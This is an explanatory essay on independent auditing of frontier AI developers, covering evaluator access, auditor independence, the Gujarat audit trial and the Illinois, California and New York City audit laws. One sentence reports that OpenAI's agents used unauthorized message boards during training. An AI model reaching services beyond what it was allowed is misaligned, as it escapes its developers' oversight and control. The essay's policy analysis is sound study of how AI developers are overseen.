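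OpenAI also restricts what evaluators may publish from conversations with its staff. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for two weeks, Apollo can't use this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in another way, such as from a log. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over facts that only its employees know. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

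According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is much harder to justify for a finding that the company skipped a test, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions, which is a useful feature that other companies could copy. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

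### Trade secrets and security

Evaluators with deep access will see valuable secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues accept that the risk to those secrets is greater when evaluators work on site. They suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. Inspectors already work on site in industries such as banking, nuclear power and meat production.

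The difficulty is greater for METR because it has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a careful evaluator who knows how one company solved a problem may find it hard to ignore that while assessing the other. METR could use a separate team for each company, but a small organization may not have enough specialists.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to restrict publication than to restrict access. An auditor can read how Halden trains its models and publish only that three tests were late, without helping a competitor. When the evidence for a finding is itself secret, a board or regulator can read the full version. Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, or having AI summarize material that no outsider may read. An AI summary would be weak evidence if the company controlled the AI that wrote it. METR faced a similar problem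 when it had an OpenAI model analyze the Hugging Face transcripts.

Attackers may also target the evaluators themselves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

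Each outside evaluator that receives a developer's secret files gives attackers another place to steal them from. On-site work largely removes this risk because the files stay on the company's systems. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that embedded evaluators can see more sensitive material with better security than remote ones. However, on-site evaluators lose some independence. Transluce's staff, for example, will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, an arrangement that may let the company see what evaluators are looking for.

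Companies may also fear that evaluators will uncover wrongdoing and expose them to lawsuits. Agreed procedures for publication and legally required disclosure can reduce the uncertainty. But this fear is a poor reason to limit an audit, since finding broken promises is part of an auditor's job.

### Yearly audits of models that change monthly

Illinois requires one audit a year. Suppose Halden releases a new model on the first day of every month, and its auditor examines the models released in 2028. The auditor delivers the report at the end of February 2029, and Halden publishes it 30 days later, the latest date the law allows. By then, Halden has released three models that the report doesn't cover. Just before the next yearly report appears, there are fifteen.

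A report can miss important events that happen soon after the period it covers. METR published its study of four developers, including OpenAI, in May 2026, but the study covered only February 16 to March 16. It therefore could not have detected that OpenAI's agents were using unauthorized message boards during training in May.

Some findings last longer than others. A model's test score is out of date as soon as the developer changes the model, but a finding that software prevents employees from using untested models can remain true through many releases. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. The finding about Halden's software lock might hold only while every model passes through the same release system, in which case it would expire the day Halden switched to a new one.

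They propose combining three kinds of review. At Halden, these might work as follows:

- Once a year, the auditor examines things that change slowly, such as whether safety staff have enough power to stop a release.
- A new model or a serious incident triggers a short review of the parts it affects.
- Software checks every day that each model in use has a test result on file, and alerts the auditor if one is missing.

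The daily check would have flagged Halden's late tests on the first day employees used the models, but the yearly audit found them too late for Halden to prevent the use of untested models.

Event-triggered reviews need a trigger that the company can't easily avoid. The Illinois law requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but lets the developer explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications count as substantial. If the same rule triggered audits, Halden could avoid one by calling a new model a minor update. A more objective trigger would be any new set of weights that more than 50 employees use.

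Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives officials more recent information than a yearly audit, but the company writes the summary, and no outsider has to check it until the next audit.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by embedded evaluators, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They accept periodic reviews, with extra ones after major events, only as an interim arrangement. They also list unannounced reviews as an option, which would give a company less chance to prepare.

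Continuous assessment requires more time from the few available specialists, and it may make them less critical. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems. Automated checks avoid the risk of capture, but can detect only the failures someone thought to look for.

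## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

An auditor may go easy on a company because they are friendly with its staff. They may also want to keep the contract, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in western India.

### How an auditor becomes lenient

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that they hire themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how this market went wrong:

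1. Plants look for an auditor who will write a favorable report, and make payment depend on getting one.
2. Auditors learn that a reputation for leniency brings in clients.
3. Once both sides know the result in advance, measuring pollution is a wasted expense, so auditors skip it and cut their prices.
4. The price falls below the cost of honest work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid 24,000 on average.
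5. The regulator stops relying on the reports, so a false one carries little risk.

Plant owners went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on the audits, but they lost.

An auditor can become lenient in the same way without any secret deal. Suppose the auditor of Halden, the invented AI developer, makes a profit of $400,000 a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five years, for a total of $2 million. Reporting Halden's three late safety tests would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, an average loss of $600,000. If the auditor leaves the tests out, it has a 2% chance of being found out and losing $5 million in other business, an average loss of $100,000. The auditor is therefore $500,000 better off on average if it leaves them out.

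Either of two changes would reverse this. If a public agency assigned the auditor, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting honestly and would lose $100,000 by being lenient. If Halden still chose the auditor but inspectors re-examined enough audits to raise the chance of discovering leniency to 20%, leniency would cost the auditor $1 million on average and save it only $600,000.

### The Gujarat trial

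Duflo and her colleagues tested both changes together. With Gujarat's pollution regulator, they took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and put about half, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
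- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, but those plants' auditors did not know this might happen. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

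| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, but the re-checks found that 59% did. False reports clustered just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reporting by about four-fifths. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

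About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary) lower at the plants with the new audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

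The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers consider those readings genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

The trial tested a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had an effect of their own. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditor, lenient auditors would still win clients, even with re-checks. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the measurements, even an assigned auditor might skip them.

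### How far the trial carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is the same when an AI developer hires its auditor, but the auditor's work is harder to check. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second AI auditor can compare test dates or recalculate a score from the raw results. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether Halden's safety staff have enough power to stop a release. Paying auditors for accuracy would work for dates and scores, but it might tempt them to neglect questions that nobody can re-check.

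Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from. In the trial's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, whereas perhaps a handful of organizations could audit a frontier developer. A lottery among three candidates would add little randomness, but it matters more that Halden couldn't pick or dismiss the winner. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might last longer than a year when clients are complicated, since an auditor needs time to learn their affairs.

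One advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. The researchers accept this but say that in recent American experience, even very concentrated markets for financial auditing and credit ratings did not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the people doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

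### Supplier audits and rotation

In supply chains, too, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found this in an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors also reported fewer violations when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

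These audits were not randomly assigned, so differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern. But they resemble AI audits more closely than pollution readings do, because an auditor of working conditions has to interview people and judge what they say. The AI equivalent of the buyer would be a large customer or an insurer that pays for the audit because it would bear some of the loss if the product failed.

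The finding about repeat visits supports rotating auditors, but other evidence is less favorable. Under Gujarat's old rules, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. Rotation ends a long relationship, but the next auditor still has to please the client that hires it. In American accounting, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found lower-quality financial reports when an audit firm was in its second or third year with a client than when it had served for four to eight years. They found no decline in quality after nine years or more.

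After the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. It did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of doing so. A similar rule would make sense for frontier AI. The same organization could audit a company for several years, so that its knowledge of the company's systems isn't lost, while its staff on the audit change a few at a time.

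### The Illinois payment rule

The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly addresses the most obvious ways a developer could buy a favorable report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee or its amount depend on the audit's results. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

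But the developer still hires the auditor every year. Halden couldn't promise a bonus for a clean report, but it could replace the auditor that reported its late tests, and the next auditor would know why. Random assignment removed this pressure in Gujarat, but nothing in the Illinois audit clause does.

The rule also doesn't define "financial interest." The term clearly covers an auditor that owns Halden's shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting firm that earns $1 million from the audit and $20 million from installing Halden's software for other clients. American law limits which other services a company's financial auditor may sell to it, partly because a large side contract can matter more to the auditor than the audit fee. An Illinois developer and its auditor will have to decide for themselves what the term covers, at least until the attorney general or a court does.

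Levi and colleagues note that the law requires the auditor to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The engrossed text lets a firm meet this requirement through employees or contractors, so an accounting firm could lead an audit and bring in specialists. The audit clause does not require any official to approve the auditor beforehand or re-examine its work afterwards.

### California's designation and registration rules

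California chose to oversee auditors instead of requiring audits. Two laws of September 9, 2026 assign that oversight to the state's Government Operations Agency.

The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates the independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish criteria for designation by January 1, 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its methods, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Each year, an IVO must also report changes in its methods and in any funding relevant to its independence.

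An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule guards against disguised bribes, but it doesn't ensure that fees are high enough. In Gujarat, the market rate of 24,000 rupees was too low to pay for honest work. The agency could address this by asking applicants to show that their fees cover the testing they promise.

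No company has to hire an IVO. The designation is mainly a mark of quality, though an audit that follows a standard identified under the law can also count as evidence in court.

The second law is compulsory for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition probably excludes tests that only measure what a model can do, as well as most research by uninvited outsiders, who can't see internal controls.

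A registered auditor may not have any interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and may not audit a system or process that it designed or ran. The law states that reasonable payment for the audit is not in itself such an interest. The three state laws compare with the Gujarat reforms as follows.

| Gujarat reform | Illinois | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
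| Outsiders assign the auditor | No, the developer hires it | No | No |
| A central pool pays a fee that covers the work | No, but pay can't depend on the result | No, but pay can't depend on the result | No |
| Someone re-checks a random sample | Not in the audit clause | Not required | No, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct |
| Accuracy affects the auditor's income | No direct link | Possible loss of designation | Possible removal from the registry |

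All three laws restrict the relationship between auditor and auditee, but they still let the auditee choose its auditor. In the Halden example, they would remove the auditor's chance of a bonus but leave most of the $600,000 that an honest finding would cost it. California adds some risk for a dishonest auditor, though how much depends on whether the agency discovers bad audits.

### How California softened its employment bans

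The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as a fee. An auditor who hopes to work for Halden next year has a reason not to embarrass it. One who worked there last year may be judging their own decisions or those of friends.

An early version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with an auditee within 12 months of completing an audit. Lawmakers then added a matching ban in the other direction, so that an auditor couldn't audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The version of July 2025 contained both, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Before passage, they weakened both bans:

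| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the auditee after an audit | Banned for 12 months | Banned only while the person is taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a recent employer | Banned for 12 months after any employment | Banned for 12 months only if the person's job there involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit |

The final law is stricter than the earlier text in one respect. It bans auditors from looking for or negotiating a job with the auditee during the audit, not just from accepting one. But a member of Halden's audit team could still finish the audit on a Friday, apply to Halden on Monday and start a week later. The ban on negotiating would also be hard to enforce, because an informal conversation leaves no record.

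There are reasonable arguments for the weaker rule. California law generally protects people's freedom to work where they like, and the earlier text had to override that protection. A long ban could also discourage the few people who can do these audits. Someone who audited three frontier developers in one year could not take a job at any of them the following year, and the field has few other employers at that level.

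Narrowing the ban on auditing a former employer is easier to defend. A lawyer who reviewed Halden's office leases last year has no reason to protect its safety tests. Even a strict ban of this kind restricts people little, because a former Halden engineer can still audit every other developer. A short waiting period before auditors can work for a developer they audited, perhaps six months and only for the senior people who sign the report, would have been a better compromise than no waiting period.

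Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules. Those rules also cover competence and objectivity, but they were written mainly with financial information in mind.

### What supervising an auditor involves

Rules on independence work only if someone checks whether auditors follow them. The United States introduced such checks for financial auditing after Enron. Duflo and colleagues note that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. The board's work has three parts, each of which has an AI equivalent.

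Accreditation determines who may do the work. Before accrediting an AI auditor, the supervisor might ask to see sample reports, check the staff's technical skills and set a test, such as finding faults planted in a fictional company's records. California requires much less from applicants to its registry, who submit only a name, contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an outline of their procedures.

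Re-inspection checks whether the auditor did the work properly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the board to inspect the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, whether or not anyone has complained. Inspectors check whether the evidence in the files of particular audits supports the opinion. At Halden, they could take the auditor's working papers, compare a sample of test dates with the original logs and repeat one of the model tests.

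Discipline gives auditors a reason to care about the result. A supervisor needs a range of penalties, from a warning or a fine to a ban, because it may hesitate to act if its only option is to end an auditor's career. The accounting board can fine both firms and individuals. California's agency can remove an auditor from the registry after notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

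The weakest part of California's system is re-inspection. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but the law doesn't provide for routine checks. New York City received hardly any complaints under its hiring-tool law. Complaints about lenient AI auditors may be even rarer, because the auditee is happy with the report and the public can't see what the auditor left out. Employees of the audit firm are the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 protects employees who report violations. It also requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, so inspectors could examine them later.

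### Registration without standards

Business groups objected that California was regulating AI auditors before anyone had agreed on what a good AI audit is. In 2025 a coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce said that poor audits "could damage trust in both the technology and the auditing process itself", according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. The state's accountancy board also expected inconsistencies in who performed audits and how they performed them.

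Registration could make this worse by giving a weak auditor false credibility. Under the final law, auditors must show their state registration number in all advertising. The agency must say on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the advertisements don't have to repeat this. A customer who sees "registered with the State of California" could easily think the state has tested the auditor's methods.

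The final text does little to address the objection. An earlier version required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge them against recognized standards. According to CalMatters, auditors must now cite any standards they use and give the basis for any claims about accuracy. They must follow recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

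A June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI audits. The Chamber opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing in part that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the commission's size. The final law dropped the commission and asked the agency to consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it doesn't require the agency to write standards for the audits themselves.

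A registry can still be useful without complete standards. It shows who is selling audits, gives people somewhere to report misconduct and lets the state remove a dishonest auditor. The agency also has the power to adopt further professional rules before registration becomes compulsory in 2029. Until it adopts them, it could prevent some confusion by requiring the words "not assessed by the state" next to an auditor's registration number.

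Other lawmakers are considering licenses, which normally require applicants to pass some test of competence. Virginia has told a state technology commission to recommend a law on licensing AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. In Congress, a discussion draft of June 2026 would have a federal center license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules and suspend those that broke them. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year, so they would still hire their own auditors.

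### Are there enough auditors?

Business groups exaggerated when they told California lawmakers in 2025 that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", and several organizations now work inside frontier developers. But most of these organizations' experience is in testing models and reviewing risk reports, and few have judged whether a company complied with a law.

The number of people needed depends mostly on how deep and frequent the audits are. If Illinois covered six developers and each yearly audit took eight specialists three months, the audits would need the equivalent of twelve full-time people. Keeping a permanent team of eight at each developer would take 48 people, not counting anyone who re-checks their work.

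*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems from other industries and estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model audits, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and the risks are high. Under its proposal, private auditors overseen by public bodies would do most governance and security audits and most tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

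Public auditors have no clients to lose, but a minister or governor who wants an AI company to invest locally can pressure their agency. An agency that can't match the industry's salaries may also lose its best people to the companies they audit. A cheaper arrangement, modeled on the Gujarat trial, would have private auditors do most of the work and a small public team repeat part of it. In the example above, re-checking a fifth of the 12 auditors' work would take two or three public auditors.

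Supervision can also reduce the number of auditors. The agency estimated in 2025 that running California's registry under the bill as then written would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. The law caps the fees at the program's reasonable costs and allows them to be lower, so the legislature could pay the difference.

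Better pay would attract more auditors. In Gujarat, auditors offered to do more work under the new rules than the trial needed, probably because the fees were higher. Judging by the supplier audits, training probably matters too. A new auditor could learn by joining the public team's re-checks before leading an audit.

### Paying from a common pool

With pooled funding, an auditor's income doesn't depend on any single developer. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework called on government to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and to explore licensing evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic would be one of the companies audited, so its support removes one obstacle to pooled funding but isn't evidence that it works.

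A pool does not help much if developers still choose their auditors. Halden could pay into a common fund and still ask for the most lenient firm. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about plants in Gujarat. The pool therefore needs an independent body to assign auditors. If developers ran that body, they could favor lenient firms for the whole industry, while government officials could use it to send the harshest auditor to a company that had criticized them. Assigning qualified auditors at random, after checking for conflicts of interest, would limit both dangers.

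Developers may object that an auditor with no knowledge of their systems would waste their engineers' time. Three-year assignments would address much of this concern by giving the auditor time to learn the systems. Developers may also worry that an assigned auditor might work for a competitor. A developer could reject one candidate by showing a specific conflict of interest, but not because it expected a tough report.

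The pool would also need reliable funding, because companies that contribute voluntarily can threaten to stop. A compulsory levy avoids this, and Illinois already has a limited version. According to Levi and colleagues, the state's emergency management agency may charge the large developers shared fees to cover the cost of administering the law. If lawmakers extended those fees to pay for the audits and let the agency assign the auditors, an auditor could report Halden's late tests without risking next year's contract.

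## Duties to publish and report the results

Illinois and New York City both require companies to publish audit results, in the hope that readers will put pressure on companies that do badly. The Illinois duty starts in 2028, so nobody yet knows how well it will work. The New York City duty has applied to hiring tools since July 2023, and researchers have examined the results in detail.

### How publication is meant to work

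Suppose an audit shows that the hiring tool made by Corvane, the invented firm, rejects far more women than men. Once the result is public, applicants can avoid employers that use the tool, and employers can buy a competitor's. Investors may worry about lawsuits. A civil rights agency can open an investigation, and a rejected applicant can take the figures to a lawyer. If Corvane expects these reactions, it may fix the tool before the audit.

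Any reaction to a published audit report depends on someone finding it, understanding it and having an alternative. An applicant who needs a job will probably apply anyway, especially if other employers publish nothing about their methods.

Publication can also inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes the dilemma that regulating early may produce bad rules but waiting may leave people unprotected. It supports having companies disclose evidence about how they manage risk, and having government bodies check that evidence, so that later rules are better informed.

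Gender Shades, the audit of face-analysis programs, suggests that publishing audit results can lead companies to change their products. In that case, the researchers published the results themselves. Under the Illinois and New York City laws, however, the audited developer or the employer using the tool publishes them, and either may have reasons to make unfavorable results hard to find.

### The Illinois audit report

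Under the Illinois General Assembly's final Act, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied. It must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations for improvement, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and identify the people who carried it out and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

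The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so a slow audit delays publication. The Act also doesn't say who writes the summary, so Halden, the invented AI developer, could write its own and mention its three late safety tests only in the last line.

### One section or the whole Act

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10. Law firms, however, describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Latham & Watkins write that the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with "the Act's requirements", and Cooley gives a similar account.

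| Inside Section 10 | Outside Section 10 |
|---|---|
| Writing, publishing and following a frontier AI framework | Reporting critical safety incidents |
| Publishing a report with each new model | Registering with the state and paying fees |
| Sending the state summaries of risks from internal use | Protecting whistleblowers |
| Making no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | |

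The narrow reading is better. The audit clause uses "this Section" to describe what the auditor must judge and "this Act" to describe which documents the auditor may see, so the difference looks deliberate.

Section 17 gives some support to the broad reading. It lets developers follow a federal law instead if the state considers it equivalent. The federal law must require audits of both catastrophic-risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This wording would be odd if the Illinois audit left out incident reporting.

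Under the narrow reading, an auditor could find that Halden had substantially complied even though it had hidden a serious incident from the state. The audit would still cover Halden's procedures for handling incidents, because every framework must describe them. A developer and its auditor can agree to cover the whole Act. If they don't, the published report should state that it covers only one section, since readers of the law firms' summaries would assume it covers more.

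### Redactions

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

In Halden's case, the developer could remove a description of how the auditor got past its safeguards, because attackers could copy the method. It could probably also remove details of how it trains its models. Removing the finding that it tested three models late would be much harder to justify.

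The developer makes the redactions, and the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. Under the Act, officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so they would have to judge whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers. The Act exempts any unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected the state to obtain some. The attorney general might get one through an investigation or a lawsuit, but the audit clause doesn't give the state a way to obtain one.

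An Illinois auditor has no explicit right to comment on redactions, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements. By contrast, when METR assessed Anthropic, it could say whether its findings depended on material that Anthropic had removed.

The developer must at least keep the unredacted version until five years after the model's deployment ends. A better rule would require the developer to give that version to the attorney general at the outset. Officials could then challenge excessive redactions, and the exemption from public-records requests would still protect real secrets.

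### Penalties, and the missing duty to act

The civil penalty for a large frontier developer depends on how severe the violation is. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. The penalties apply to a developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- has no independent audit;
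- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%, which would be $30 million for the same company. For Halden, which has $2 billion in revenue, the Illinois maximums are 0.05% and 0.15%.

The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the Act doesn't explain. The maximum would be $1 million if Halden's three late tests counted as one violation, and could be $7 million, or 0.35% of Halden's revenue, if they counted as three. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act doesn't give the public a right to sue over violations.

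Failing to follow the auditor's recommendations is not on the list, and no other clause requires the developer to follow them. Halden's auditor might recommend a software lock that keeps employees from using untested models. Halden could publish the recommendation and ignore it without breaking any rule. But if it then tested another model late, it would break its framework again and could face the higher penalty for a later violation. The attorney general could use the published recommendation to argue that Halden knew how to prevent the problem.

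A favorable audit does not rule out a penalty. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied", while the penalty clause covers any failure to follow the framework. Halden could therefore receive a good overall verdict and still be sued over one late test. The size of the penalty would depend on how serious the failure was.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a summary of each yearly bias audit of an automated hiring tool. The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60.

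For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way.

US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law often use the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether discrimination occurred. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool.

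### How many employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched for audit reports from 391 employers and for the notices that tell applicants an employer uses an automated tool. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
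|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops and warehouses. The students didn't apply for the jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

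The 95% of employers without a report didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use an automated tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one, or might have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell whether such an employer has violated the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

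Some employers probably withheld bad results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, though it might have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

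An employer can have a financial reason to withhold its report. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as $547,500 a year. Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.60 raises an employer's chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by five percentage points, an average cost of $100,000. If the city catches one in fifty employers that withhold reports and fines them the maximum for a full year, withholding costs an employer about $11,000 on average. The city would have to catch nearly one in five for publishing to be cheaper.

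Reports that employers did publish were often hard to find or use. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages per search for an audit report, often without success. The reports gave tables of rates with little explanation, and some didn't make clear that a lower ratio is worse. Applicants also had no comparable figures for decisions made by people, since the law doesn't require employers to measure bias in those.

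### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours and produced 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while only nine of the 386 ratios in the earlier study were that low. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one audit contains many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and every combination of the two has 23. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, the rate in the earlier study, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that almost all its ratios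 were above 0.8, even if a critic correctly pointed out that nearly half of its audits had found a problem.

Missing data makes the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. In an invented example, the tool selected 80 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group. The background of another 100 applicants is unknown, and the group selected most often has a selection rate of 50%.

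| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 80 of 200, or 40% | 0.80 |
| All belong to the group, and none was selected | 80 of 300, or 27% | 0.53 |
| All belong to the group, and all were selected | 180 of 300, or 60% | 1.20 |

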